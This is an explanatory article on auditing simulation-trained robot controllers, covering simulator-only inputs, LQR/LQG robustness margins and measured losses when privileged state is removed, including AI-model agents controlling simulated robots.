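# Does Every Input of a Learned Controller Have a Real Sensor? Auditing Policies Trained in Simulation

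## What does a learned controller read, and why can a simulator give it readings no machine has?

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a function that turns a list of numbers about a machine and its surroundings into commands for the machine's motors. Engineers train the policy instead of writing its rules by hand. For walking robots, robot arms and underwater vehicles, they often train it in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would move under given commands, and then copy it onto the real machine.

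A policy's inputs, which research papers call observations, are the numbers it reads. During training, they all come from the simulator's memory. On the real machine, each input needs another source, and a few may have none. A policy that depends on one of those few can pass every simulated test and then lack that input on the real machine.

### The control loop

A policy works in a loop. Sensors produce readings, the policy computes commands from them, actuators such as motors or thrusters carry out the commands, the machine moves, and the sensors produce new readings. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) describe a typical case in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. They trained a policy to read 48 numbers and output a target angle for each joint, 50 times a second. A much simpler controller then turns each target angle into a motor torque.

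The training method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the training program computes a reward, a number that rises when the robot moves at the commanded speed and falls when, say, a thigh hits the ground. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. For an underwater vehicle with eight thrusters, *Knowledge-Distilled End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Smooth 6-DOF Thrust Control* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

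$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over many runs.

Training a controller takes many runs. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz ran 4,096 simulated robots at once on a single graphics card, and training still took about three hours. Nobody could do that with 4,096 real robots, most of which would fall repeatedly during the first hour.

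### State and input

The state of a system is the full set of quantities that determine what it does next. For a walking robot that means the position, orientation and velocity of the trunk and of every leg segment, the masses of the parts, the friction under each foot, and more besides. The policy's inputs usually cover only some of this. The name for the situation is a partially observed Markov decision process, and it fits on one line:

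$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t)$$

The next state depends on the current state s_t and the action a_t. The input o_t depends on s_t, possibly with noise, and the policy π chooses a_t from o_t without direct access to s_t. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) uses this setup. Its policy gets 77 numbers instead of the full state because no sensor directly measures the physical parameters that vary from run to run. Some policies also read a few earlier inputs or actions, which lets them infer part of what a single reading leaves out.

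On a real machine, the hardware limits what O can deliver, but in a simulator O is code, so whoever sets up the training can make it return anything in the state.

The simulator always has the robot's whole state available, because its physics engine needs the position and velocity of every part at one step to compute the next. In Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's setup, each step was two milliseconds, and the policy made a decision every ten steps. The positions and velocities are already in memory, so reporting one of them takes a line of code.

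Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots in simulation, has a public file of ready-made input functions, *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.observations*. One of them, `base_lin_vel`, returns the stored linear velocity of the robot's base (its trunk). Another, `root_pos_w`, returns the trunk's position in the simulated world. Neither function models a sensor. Each is labeled with its unit, axes and type ("RootState"), but not with what would supply the number on a real robot.

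Even a simulated "sensor" may report quantities that the real device does not measure. An inertial measurement unit (IMU), which nearly every walking robot carries, measures angular velocity with a gyroscope and acceleration, including gravity, with an accelerometer. Up to version 2 of Isaac Lab, the simulated `Imu` also reported position, orientation and linear velocity. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.imu.imu* shows that it computed acceleration by subtracting successive exact velocities and dividing by the time step. A real robot has to work out velocity from acceleration, which is much harder.

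In version 3.0, Isaac Lab's developers renamed the old `Imu` object PVA, for pose, velocity and acceleration, because it provided "far more than a real inertial measurement unit measures", according to the migration guide. The new `Imu` returns only angular velocity and linear acceleration. But the PVA object is still called a "sensor", and functions that return its exact orientation are still listed under "Sensors" in the file of input functions. Isaac Lab's *Pose Velocity Acceleration (PVA) Sensor* at least calls it a "ground-truth sensor", ground truth being the usual term for a simulator's exact values. The simulator Genesis World separates the two more clearly, with one call for an IMU's measured reading and another for the ground truth.

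### The velocity that an IMU does not measure

The trunk's linear velocity, meaning how fast and in which direction the body travels, is a very common input for walking policies. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) prints the input lists for several four-legged robots and for the Unitree H1 humanoid, and in each list the first three numbers are base linear velocity. (The last 187 are heights of the surrounding terrain, which raise a similar question.)

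LeggedGym-Ex, a codebase for training legged robots, also puts the base's linear velocity, `base_lin_vel`, first in the list of inputs in its training code. Its deployment guide, *Deploy to Real Robot*, reprints that code and warns directly above it that "this information can not be obtained directly through sensors on the robot". The robot's IMU measures angular velocity and orientation, and its joint encoders measure joint angles and speeds. The guide therefore says to delete linear velocity from the inputs and train a new policy before putting anything on the real robot, a Unitree Go2. The new policy's reward climbs more slowly and drops towards the end of training, which the guide attributes mainly to the missing information.

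Why can the IMU not supply it? Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and at a constant walking speed, as *STRIDE* (2026) points out, the acceleration is zero. Apart from the bounce of each step, a robot moving steadily at one metre per second and a robot standing still give an accelerometer the same thing to measure. Software can start from a known velocity and add up the accelerations since then:

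$$\hat{v}(t) = v(0) + \int_0^t a(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Errors add up too. If the accelerometer reads too high by a constant b, the velocity estimate is off by b·t after t seconds. A bias of 0.05 metres per second squared produces an error of half a metre per second after ten seconds. The software also has to subtract gravity, which requires knowing the robot's exact tilt. A tilt error of one degree leaves about 0.17 metres per second squared of gravity in the measured acceleration. After ten seconds, that adds an error of 1.7 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk.

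Practitioners regularly run into this problem. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that velocity estimates from acceleration often diverge because of sensor bias, and trains a separate network to estimate velocity from the IMU and joint encoders together. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) leaves velocity out because the robot's compact body and limited sensing make the estimate hard to stabilise, and gives the policy its last three actions as a partial substitute. In *How to give velocity command and line velocity obs of robot*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, kanghua151 wanted to run a ready-trained policy on a small robot dog with eight joints and an IMU, but got stuck because "IMU only give acceleration, not velocity!"

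### Five kinds of input

What would supply each number on the real machine? The possible answers sort inputs into five kinds.

| Kind | Source in service | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | A physical sensor | The angle of a knee joint, from its encoder |
| Estimated | Software that works from sensor readings | The velocity of a ball, from successive estimates of its position |
| Commanded | A person, or a planning program | The desired walking speed, from a joystick |
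| Remembered | The controller's own memory | The action that the policy chose one step earlier |
| Simulator-only | Nothing on the machine | The exact friction coefficient of the floor |

The humanoid in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026), a Unitree G1 that balances on one leg, has four of the five. Everything the policy reads about the robot's own state comes from the joint encoders and the IMU, some directly and some through a calculation of how the centre of mass moves. The reference for the robot to follow comes from a stored motion command, and the controller keeps the previous action.

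The distinction between measured and estimated inputs is not always clear. Many walking policies read the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, which indicates how far the robot leans. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026), like most papers, lists this direction as something the IMU provides. But the IMU on the Solo12 robot computes orientation from raw gyroscope and accelerometer data with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings into a running estimate. Strictly speaking, the orientation is therefore an estimate, even though it comes from the IMU. Treating it as measured is usually harmless, though the filter can be wrong.

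An estimated input can also have a value when no current measurement supports it. The small humanoid in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) plays with a ball, and all its inputs come from its onboard state estimator. When the ball is out of view, the software replaces its position with a placeholder and sets its velocity to zero. A velocity of zero can therefore mean that the ball is at rest or out of view, and the policy needs other inputs to tell these apart. The design includes two, which indicate how reliable the estimate is.

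Researchers call simulator-only signals "privileged information." NVIDIA's *Leveraging Privileged Information* gives ground friction and exact object poses as examples. A robot with a camera may well estimate where an object is, but that estimate is an ordinary input with some error, not an exact pose. In *Spatiotemporal Agility* (2026), which is about a four-legged robot that intercepts moving targets, the policy's input has 46 numbers. The privileged version has 148, and the additions include the body's linear velocity, the contact forces on the feet, friction coefficients, and the masses of the legs and the base.

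Which of these kinds a quantity belongs to depends on the machine. Linear velocity is simulator-only for the salamander robot as its designers built it. On the Go1 it is an estimated input, because Dowdy and Chagas Vaz wrote a Kalman filter to compute it. (Their paper groups it with the "states related to IMU sensors", which could be misread as meaning that the IMU measures it.) It is also estimated on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) took all the readings of the robot's motion from the simulator's state during training and from Spot's built-in state estimator on the hardware. Joint torque also varies by machine. Spot's motors sense it, but Miller and colleagues note that many other robots have no measurement of output torque. If an input list is copied from a Spot project to a cheaper robot, a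 measured input can become simulator-only without any change in the code, so an audit has to trace each input on the particular machine that will run the policy.

### Use in training and use in service

A simulator-only signal in the training program is not a fault in itself. Much depends on which part of the program reads it.

The reward is the most common place. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz reward their robot for matching the commanded speed, so the training program has to know the actual speed at every step, and the simulator supplies it. Once the robot is in service nobody computes a reward, and the need for the signal goes away. The reply that kanghua151 received on the forum rests on this: keep the velocity in the reward, give the policy only the speed it should reach, and let it act on joint readings and tilt. (The alternative in the same reply was to estimate the velocity with a filter.)

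Simulator-only signals can also go to the critic, a separate network that predicts future reward to help the training algorithm judge actions. The critic is not used after training. Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on robot learning, describes a humanoid called FALCON whose policy reads current and recent measurements from the robot's own joint and body sensors, while the critic also gets the velocity of the body and the force on the hands. Engineers can also train one policy, the teacher, on simulator-only signals, then train a second policy to imitate the teacher without those signals.

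In all these arrangements, the signal shapes the policy only during training. The machine depends on the signal in service only if the deployed policy reads it. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, tells students to make this distinction explicit and warns against accidentally feeding a contact label, an exact velocity or a terrain map to a policy that will not have them on the robot. Isaac Lab's *Training a Gear Insertion Policy and ROS Deployment* likewise restricts the policy's inputs to what real sensors provide.

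This mistake is easy to make by accident, because `base_lin_vel` returns the same exact value whether the designer uses it in the reward, the critic's inputs or the policy's inputs, and the simulation runs without error in each case. A variable's name in the deployed software doesn't show that a sensor measures it, either. The G1 humanoid's software has variables for the trunk's absolute position and linear velocity, which no onboard sensor measures directly, and sets both to zero. This doesn't harm the policy, because it reads the motion of the centre of mass relative to the supporting foot, and the two unknown quantities cancel exactly in the subtraction.

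## Why does a controller fail when one of its inputs is missing or only approximate?

The G1's software can set two unknown quantities to zero because they cancel. In most controllers, errors in the inputs don't cancel, so a wrong input changes the command. The command moves the machine, and the motion changes the next inputs, so the error affects later commands too. It may then fade, persist or grow. A cart on a straight track can show all three cases.

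### A cart that needs its velocity

Let x be the cart's distance from a target, v its velocity and u the acceleration that the controller commands. There is no friction, so x'' = u. The controller is

$$u = -4x - 4v$$

The first term pulls the cart towards the target and the second acts as a brake. Since v is x', the cart obeys

$$x'' + 4x' + 4x = 0$$

Trying a solution of the form e^{st} gives s² + 4s + 4 = (s + 2)² = 0. Control engineers call the solutions for s the poles. A pole with a negative real part gives motion that dies away, a positive real part gives motion that grows, and a purely imaginary pair gives oscillation of constant amplitude. Here both poles are at −2. If the cart is released at rest one metre from the target, it follows x(t) = (1 + 2t)e^{−2t} and is within 2 cm of the target after three seconds.

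Suppose the real cart has no velocity sensor, and the software supplies a zero instead. The brake disappears and leaves x'' = −4x. The poles move to ±2i and the cart follows x(t) = cos 2t. It swings from one metre on one side to one metre on the other, with a period of 2π/2 ≈ 3.1 seconds, for ever. Changing the position gain doesn't help, because x'' = −kx oscillates for every positive k. A digital controller does slightly worse still. If it updates 100 times a second and holds each command for 10 milliseconds, its commands are on average 5 milliseconds late, and the swing grows by about 1% per second. (A real cart has some friction, which might hide this.)

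The position sensor offers a way to get the velocity back. Subtract the previous reading from the current one and divide by the time between them, h:

$$\hat{v}_k = \frac{y_k - y_{k-1}}{h}$$

If each reading has independent noise of 1 mm, the difference between two readings has noise of √2 mm, because variances add. Dividing by 0.01 seconds gives a velocity noise of 0.14 m/s. The controller multiplies this by four, so the command jitters by about 0.57 m/s², as much as the position term would contribute if the cart were 14 cm off target. The cart shakes by only about 0.16 mm because the noise changes sign too often for the cart to follow, although the motor may run hot.

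Taking the difference over ten intervals cuts the noise to 0.014 m/s but makes the estimate about 0.05 seconds old. This cart can tolerate that delay because it remains stable until the velocity is about 0.33 seconds late.

The other candidate is an accelerometer. With the same constant bias as before, b = 0.05 m/s², the velocity estimate is v + bt, and the cart obeys

$$x'' + 4x' + 4x = -4bt$$

A straight line x = αt + β satisfies this if α = −b and β = b. Once the initial transient has died away, therefore,

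$$x(t) \approx -b\,(t - 1)$$

After ten seconds the cart is 0.45 m off target, and after a minute almost 3 m. The position input is correct throughout. At ten seconds it contributes +1.8 m/s² to the command, which should bring the cart back. But the velocity estimate is 0.45 m/s, while the cart is drifting the other way at 0.05 m/s, so the brake term contributes −1.8 m/s², which cancels the position correction and lets the cart keep drifting.

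So 0.14 m/s of noise hardly moves the cart, while a slow drift carries it away. For any error e(t) in the velocity input, the right-hand side of the cart's equation becomes −4e(t). If the error oscillates at ω radians per second, the cart oscillates with it, and the ratio of the two amplitudes is

$$\frac{|x|}{|e|} = \frac{4}{\omega^2 + 4}$$

An error that changes very slowly displaces the cart by one metre for each metre per second of error. At 50 cycles per second, the displacement is about 0.00004 metres for each metre per second. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing how fast the error changes as well as how large it is.

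The same algebra covers other faults that turn up when someone connects a policy to real hardware.

| What the controller gets in place of v | The cart's equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | x'' + 2x' + 4x = 0 | It settles, after overshooting by 16% |
| A reading frozen at 0.3 m/s | x'' + 4x = −1.2 | It oscillates for ever about a point 0.3 m off target |
| The true value with its sign reversed | x'' − 4x' + 4x = 0 | Starting 1 m away, it is 7.4 m past the target after one second |

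A velocity with the wrong sign is much worse than no velocity at all, and it needs only an axis that points backwards.

### The guarantee that comes with full state

The cart's gains minimise a particular cost function, the integral of 16x² + 8v² + u² over time. A controller that minimises a cost function of this type for a linear system is called a linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. It reads the full state and multiplies it by fixed gains.

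LQR controllers tolerate a good deal of error in the model of the machine. Engineers express the tolerance as two margins. The gain margin is the range of factors m by which the actuator's effect can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the equivalent for delay, as an angle. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, showed that LQR controllers withstand large changes of both sorts. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, give the figures: any m above one half, however large, or a phase shift of up to 60 degrees. Both hold in every control channel at once, provided that the cost has no terms that multiply one actuator's command by another's. (An optimal controller with such terms can have almost no margin, as an example in the same paper shows.)

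The proof for one actuator is short. Let g(iω) be the response once round the loop, from the command through the machine and back through the controller, at frequency ω. With the extra factor m, the loop is on the edge of instability when m·g = −1 at some frequency, or g = −1/m. For an LQR controller,

$$|1 + g(i\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega$$

This keeps g out of the circle of radius one around −1, which covers the real axis from −2 to 0. If m is greater than one half, −1/m is in that range, so g can never equal it. The cart exceeds the guarantee. It is stable for every positive m and has a phase margin of 76 degrees, equivalent to a delay of about 0.32 seconds in the command.

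The LQR margins assume that the controller reads the true state. Lehtomaki and colleagues call that a basic limitation, since full state feedback "can never be exactly realized" and enough sensors may be impossible or too expensive. The usual remedy is to give the controller a Kalman filter's estimate instead. Combining LQR gains with a Kalman filter is called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, and it is optimal for a linear system with Gaussian noise. However, Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

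### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle's machine has two state variables and one sensor, which reads the first of them with noise n:

$$z_1' = z_1 + z_2 + w, \qquad z_2' = z_2 + u + w, \qquad y = z_1 + n$$

The disturbance w has intensity σ. Left alone, the machine is unstable. The cost is q(z₁ + z₂)² + u², so a larger q asks for tighter control. The optimal controller is u = −f(ẑ₁ + ẑ₂), where the hats mark the filter's estimates. The filter runs a model of the machine in parallel with the real one, and corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the sensor's reading and the model's prediction. The two gains are

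$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$$

Now let the real actuator be m times as strong as the one in the filter's model. Doyle worked out the equation for the poles of the whole loop. Stability requires all its coefficients to be positive, and two of them depend on m:

$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df > 0, \qquad 1 - (m-1)\,df > 0$$

In the stability conditions, the mismatch m − 1 is multiplied by df, the filter's gain times the controller's. With both gains at 10, the system is stable only if m is between 0.92 and 1.01. With both at 100, the range is 0.9902 to 1.0001, so an actuator 0.02% stronger than its model makes the optimal controller unstable. Even if q and σ are chosen to bring both gains close to 4, their lower limit, the actuator must be less than 6.25% stronger than its model.

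The filter does this damage because it predicts the machine's motion partly from the commands. If the actuator is stronger than in the model, the prediction is wrong in proportion to the command. The filter puts this error into its estimate, and the controller turns the estimate into another large command. Designers in the 1970s often raised q or σ to try to make a controller less sensitive, but in this example that makes the problem worse. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the LQR margins return if the filter's model gets the same change as the machine, although in service nobody knows that change in advance.

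Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall an LQG controller for a Trident submarine that made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. They blame inadequate attention to margins in general, so the episode isn't evidence against the estimator in particular.

Doyle's result removes a guarantee. It doesn't follow that every controller with an estimator is fragile, and the cart is a good counterweight. Give it an estimator that works out velocity from the position sensor and the past commands, with both of the estimator's own poles at −10. The poles of the whole loop then solve

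$$s^4 + 24s^3 + 184s^2 + 480m\,s + 400m = 0$$

and the standard stability test gives 0 < m < 8.2. The upper limit used to be infinite, but nobody is likely to install an actuator eight times too strong by accident. One has to calculate or measure the margin for each design, because with an estimator no theorem supplies it.

### Does this carry over to learned controllers?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no separate filter, and it might be hoped that trial and error finds something sturdier. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on a version of Doyle's machine sampled ten times a second. Their policy had four adjustable numbers and an internal memory, and it read only the one sensor. They started the search from 30,000 random points and improved each by 100 gradient steps. (They computed the expected reward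 exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs, which favours the learner.)

The best learned policy had a control cost about 8% higher than the LQG optimum. The optimum tolerated m between 0.9802 and 1.0007, and the learned policy tolerated a slightly wider range, 0.9633 to 1.0109. An actuator 1.1% too strong would still have made the learned policy unstable. The fragility comes from controlling this machine with one sensor for this reward, so a better learning algorithm would only bring the policy closer to the fragile optimum.

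Venkataraman and Seiler found that training with stronger disturbances shrank the controller's margins. Unlike a disturbance, which enters from outside, an actuator error acts inside the loop and scales with the command. Multiplying the command by a random factor during training did help. The margins widened as the range of factors grew, but the control cost also rose.

A second result concerns the amount of data. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a lower limit on how far a controller learned from N recorded runs falls short of the optimum, in the worst case among machines close to a given one:

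$$\text{excess cost} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H F^{-1})}{N}$$

H measures how steeply the cost rises when the controller is based on slightly wrong parameters, and F measures how much one run reveals about those parameters. In a variant of Doyle's machine, H grows as the −3/2 power of a number that sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. Reducing that number by a factor of 100 means that about a thousand times as many runs are needed to reach the same excess cost. The limit applies to any algorithm that turns the data into a stabilising linear controller, including one that stacks past inputs, a common remedy for a missing measurement. The theorem doesn't cover neural policies, but it gives no reason to think they avoid the difficulty.

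*Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983) extends the LQR margins to a class of nonlinear systems, again assuming that sensors can measure every state variable. Its controllers are also exactly optimal, whereas a neural policy is only approximately optimal.

### Inputs that never occurred in training

With a linear controller, the effect of a wrong input is easy to calculate. If the velocity input is wrongly zero, the velocity term is zero and the rest of the formula works as before. A neural network mixes its inputs through several nonlinear layers, so its response to one input depends on all the others. Training shapes that response only for the combinations of inputs it included.

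A placeholder can create a combination of inputs that the policy rarely saw in training, even if each value is common on its own. In training, trunk velocity is often zero because the robot is standing still, and the legs often swing at full stride, but the two rarely occur together because a robot that strides normally is moving. If someone connects a constant zero to the velocity input of a walking policy, the policy gets this combination at nearly every step. Training did little to discourage bad actions in that situation, so the policy's action may or may not be sensible.

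Rescaling can make filling in a missing input with zero more harmful. Training software often subtracts an input's average and divides by its standard deviation before passing it to the network. If the robot's forward speed in training averaged 0.8 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, a raw zero reaches the network as −4. Using the average as the placeholder avoids an extreme value, but the speed input then stays the same however fast the robot moves.

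No placeholder is neutral for every controller. In the earlier task, supplying zero for v only removed the brake. Suppose instead that the cart must hold a commanded speed v*, with u = −4(v − v*). If v* is 1 m/s and the software supplies zero for v, the cart keeps accelerating at 4 m/s² and reaches 20 m/s after five seconds. If the software supplies v* for v, the command is always zero and a stationary cart never starts.

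The ball-playing humanoid's placeholder zero is a different case because it is one of the policy's normal inputs, alongside the two reliability signals. Unlike a policy trained on exact velocities, that policy can learn how to handle the zero.

An estimator's error is less drastic than a constant zero, but a policy trained on a simulator's exact values has never encountered it either. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) lists rounding, drifting bias, time-correlated noise, delay, irregular timing and occasional dropouts in the joint angles, velocities and trunk poses that reach a real two-legged robot's policy. These disturb the timing of the gait and the effective feedback gains, and policies trained on perfect state become brittle. This judgement comes from a review of the field and doesn't separate the effect of one bad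 input from the rest, but it agrees with how the cart behaves when its velocity input is late or drifts.

What happens next depends on the loop. Write δ for the distance between the machine's actual state and the state it would have reached with correct inputs, and suppose that every step adds a small error e:

$$\delta_{t+1} = a\,\delta_t + e$$

If a is 0.9, each step removes a tenth of the deviation, which levels off at 10e. If a is 1.1, the deviation passes 1,000e within 50 steps, or one second for a policy that acts 50 times a second. A well-trained policy keeps a below one in the states it practised, but a may exceed one elsewhere. A steady input error can therefore do limited harm until it pushes the machine beyond those states, then quickly make it crash or fall. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the risk that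 real flight can lead their drone, which flies through gaps with 5 cm to spare, into states it practised too little. They varied the simulated conditions widely in training so that the drone would practise a wider range of states.

### When the loss does no harm

Some policies can lose an input without much consequence, sometimes because they get the same information from another input. Suppose the cart's controller takes half its braking from the velocity input and half from differences between successive positions. If the velocity input drops to zero, half the braking remains, and the cart settles with a 16% overshoot. But the policy must already be using the second source. If it receives past positions but gives them no weight, the cart oscillates when the velocity input is lost.

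An error may also grow too slowly to matter. With the biased accelerometer, a cart that starts at rest on its target is only 1.4 cm away after one second, but 45 cm away after ten. The one-second error may be acceptable if the manoeuvre lasts only a second or another sensor corrects the velocity every second. A short dropout may do little harm for the same reason. A tenth of a second after its release from one metre, the cart that gets zero for its velocity is only about 2 mm from where it should be, but after a full second it is more than 80 cm off.

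The remaining case is a quantity that the controller can recover accurately from its other inputs. The cart's velocity is an example, since two position readings and the time between them are enough to estimate it. A formal test, called observability, checks whether a given set of sensors allows this, though passing it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate in practice.

Wu and colleagues' drone shows how far a policy can make up for missing inputs. The policy gets no position or velocity, only camera images and readings of the drone's own motion and tilt, and a network with memory infers the rest. The drone flew through gaps rolled by up to 60 degrees in 29 of 30 attempts, and through steeper ones in 27 of 30. Gaps that require the drone to pitch forwards or backwards were harder. A separately trained policy passed all 15 trials at 30 degrees, but only 80% at 45 degrees and 73% at 60. In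 most failures, the upper part of the drone hit the frame. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of velocity feedback, combined with the camera losing sight of the gap. While the gap is in view, the images show how fast the drone is approaching it. Once it is out of view, the policy has to rely on its memory, and with 5 cm to spare, a small error in forward speed is enough to cause a collision.

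## How much performance is lost in measured cases?

The drone's 73% success rate on steeply pitched gaps doesn't by itself show how much performance the drone lost because velocity was missing. Measuring a loss requires two runs that differ only in whether the controller receives the simulator-only signal. Few published comparisons are that well controlled, and they measure two different losses.

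Write J(π, i) for the average score of policy π when it reads inputs i. Let s be a set of inputs that includes the simulator-only signal and o the inputs that real sensors could supply. The policies trained on them are π_s and π_o. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{swap}} = J(\pi_s, s) - J(\pi_s, o), \qquad \Delta_{\text{retrain}} = J(\pi_s, s) - J(\pi_o, o)$$

The swap loss is the performance lost when the old policy is run on the real inputs. The retraining loss is the performance still lost after a new policy is trained on those inputs. If training finds the best policy for the inputs it is given, the new policy π_o does at least as well on the real inputs o as the old policy π_s, so the retraining loss can't be larger than the swap loss. A paper that reports only the swap loss may therefore overstate the value of a missing signal.

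### An agent with and without the simulator's state

In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave one controller both kinds of access. The controller, Claude Opus 5.5, is a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic that works far more slowly than a walking policy. It receives camera images, sends a command such as a new gripper position, and receives new images. The simulated jobs include welding, folding laundry and kicking a football.

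With restricted access, the model gets the task instruction, camera images, feedback such as joint positions, and a manual of the permitted commands. Privileged access adds the simulator's state, such as object poses and contact forces. A program gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1, with credit for partial progress. The model made three attempts of up to three hours each, all from the same starting position, and kept its notes and earlier mistakes in the conversation. Its average scores over 11 simulations were as follows.

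| Access to the simulator's state | First attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Never | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Only in earlier practice | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Without the state, the model earned 0.20 less reward on its first attempt, a 59% loss, and 0.19 less on its third. Practice helped about equally with and without the state, so it didn't make up for the missing information.

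Two of the 11 simulations, football and welding, strongly influence these averages. In both, the model with the state earned full reward from the first attempt, while the model without it never did. If all the simulations count equally, these two contribute 0.18 of the 0.34, and the other nine average about 0.19.

Part of the 0.20 difference may come from seeing the task score rather than the simulator's state. Aggarwal and Welleck write that the two settings differ only in access to the state, but their definition of privileged access includes the task evaluation, which returns the current reward and whether the task counts as complete. An agent can use this information to decide when to stop and when to try something else. This could matter a good deal, because the models often misjudged their own success. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without access to the state, reported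 that the brake had stopped a forklift that had actually reversed into a wall.

The last row of the table comes closest to a swap loss. After practising with the state, the model had to do the same tasks without it, and its reward fell from 0.41 to 0.17, a loss of 0.24. The model that never had the state scored 0.22, a loss of 0.19, so the two losses are in the order the inequality predicts. The comparison is loose because Aggarwal and Welleck also changed the scenes, for instance by moving objects, when they removed the state. By its third attempt without the state, the model that had practised with it had recovered to 0.29. In football, it got no reward on the first attempt and full reward on the next two. By then it had also spent more time on the tasks than the model that never had the state, so some of its lead may come from extra practice.

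A further experiment suggests that exact numbers were only part of the reason access to the state helped so much. A "student" without access to the state could ask a "coach" for up to ten hints. The coach, another copy of the same model, had already tried the task with the state and could read the state of the student's simulation before each reply. It could describe a mistake or suggest an approach, but it could not give positions or other numbers. The student averaged 0.29 on its first attempt, recovering three quarters of the gap between 0.14 and 0.34.

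In a towel-folding task, GPT-6 Astra had spent over four hours trying to hold the towel with both grippers. Its coach suggested folding in stages with one gripper and letting the table support most of the fabric, and GPT-6 Astra finished folding the towel about 40 minutes later. The 0.29 still depends on the simulator, because the coach reads the simulator's state while the student works.

Some agents also found substitutes for missing sensors. In a whiteboard task, GPT-6 Astra controlled a humanoid that had fallen over and had no tilt sensor, so it estimated the tilt from the ceiling lines in the camera image. When playing a simulated xylophone, Claude Opus 5.5 used the microphone to detect when the mallet hit a bar and which note sounded. A fixed walking policy can't devise a substitute during a task, so it might lose more performance than these agents did.

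The simulations are also easier than real operation because their physics advances only while a command runs. A robot about to drop something stays frozen while the model computes. On a real machine, a controller that needs longer to work out what is happening would perform worse because of the delay.

### A program that reads the state and a policy that reads cameras

Aggarwal and Welleck report a larger gap in a task with a gift box, but it is harder to interpret. The AI model wrote ordinary Python programs that could read the exact state of the objects, calculate the joint angles for two robot arms and send the commands. The programs succeeded from 96.7% of 2,048 varied starting states, with a success rate of 99.8% for removing the lid and 93.7% for opening the box and moving a particular block to a tray.

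Aggarwal and Welleck then used 1,000 successful runs to train π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It received three camera views and the robot's joint readings, but no object positions. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53% after this training.

The 44-point difference can't be attributed entirely to the missing object positions, because the learner also changed, from a program that calculates its movements to a network that imitates 1,000 examples. Two further runs would separate the effects. One would give π0.5 the exact positions as an extra input, and the other would give the program positions estimated from the cameras.

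In the published results, π0.5 succeeded in 55% of attempts in scenes with unfamiliar positions, appearance and physics, so unfamiliar scenes don't explain its failures. Claude Opus 5.5, controlling the arms step by step, had the same success rate. This could mean that the camera views limit both, but two very different controllers can also reach the same score for different reasons.

Here too, the choice of measure affects how large the loss looks. The average reward of π0.5 was 0.87. Since a success earns 1, the failed attempts must have averaged about 0.72, so many came fairly close. The success rate counts those near misses as complete failures, so it makes the loss look larger than the reward does.

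### True object positions and real perception

A cleaner design keeps the program's functions the same and changes only where the positions come from. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test 12 language models on writing robot-arm programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another. Each model had one chance to write a program, and each task had 100 trials in each tier.

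| Tier | Source of object positions | Functions the program can call |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The simulator's exact state | High-level, such as finding an object's pose |
| S2 | Software that processes colour and depth images | The same high-level functions |
| S3 | As in S2 | Low-level, with examples of their use |
| S4 | As in S2 | Low-level, without examples |

Average success rose at each step from S4 to S1, but only the step from S2 to S1 adds access to a simulator-only signal. The rest of the increase comes from better tools and documentation, so the difference between S4 and S1 does not measure how much performance is lost by relying on real perception.

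Results from human-written programs give an upper limit on that loss. Seven of the researchers wrote and repeatedly corrected their own programs, using the same functions as the models. With image-based perception, these programs lifted a cube in 93% of simulated trials, stacked one cube on another in 73%, and wiped up a spill in 100%. Exact positions could therefore have raised these programs' success rates by at most 7 percentage points for lifting, 27 for stacking, and 0 for wiping. The actual loss may be smaller, because a cube can also slip for reasons unrelated to perception.

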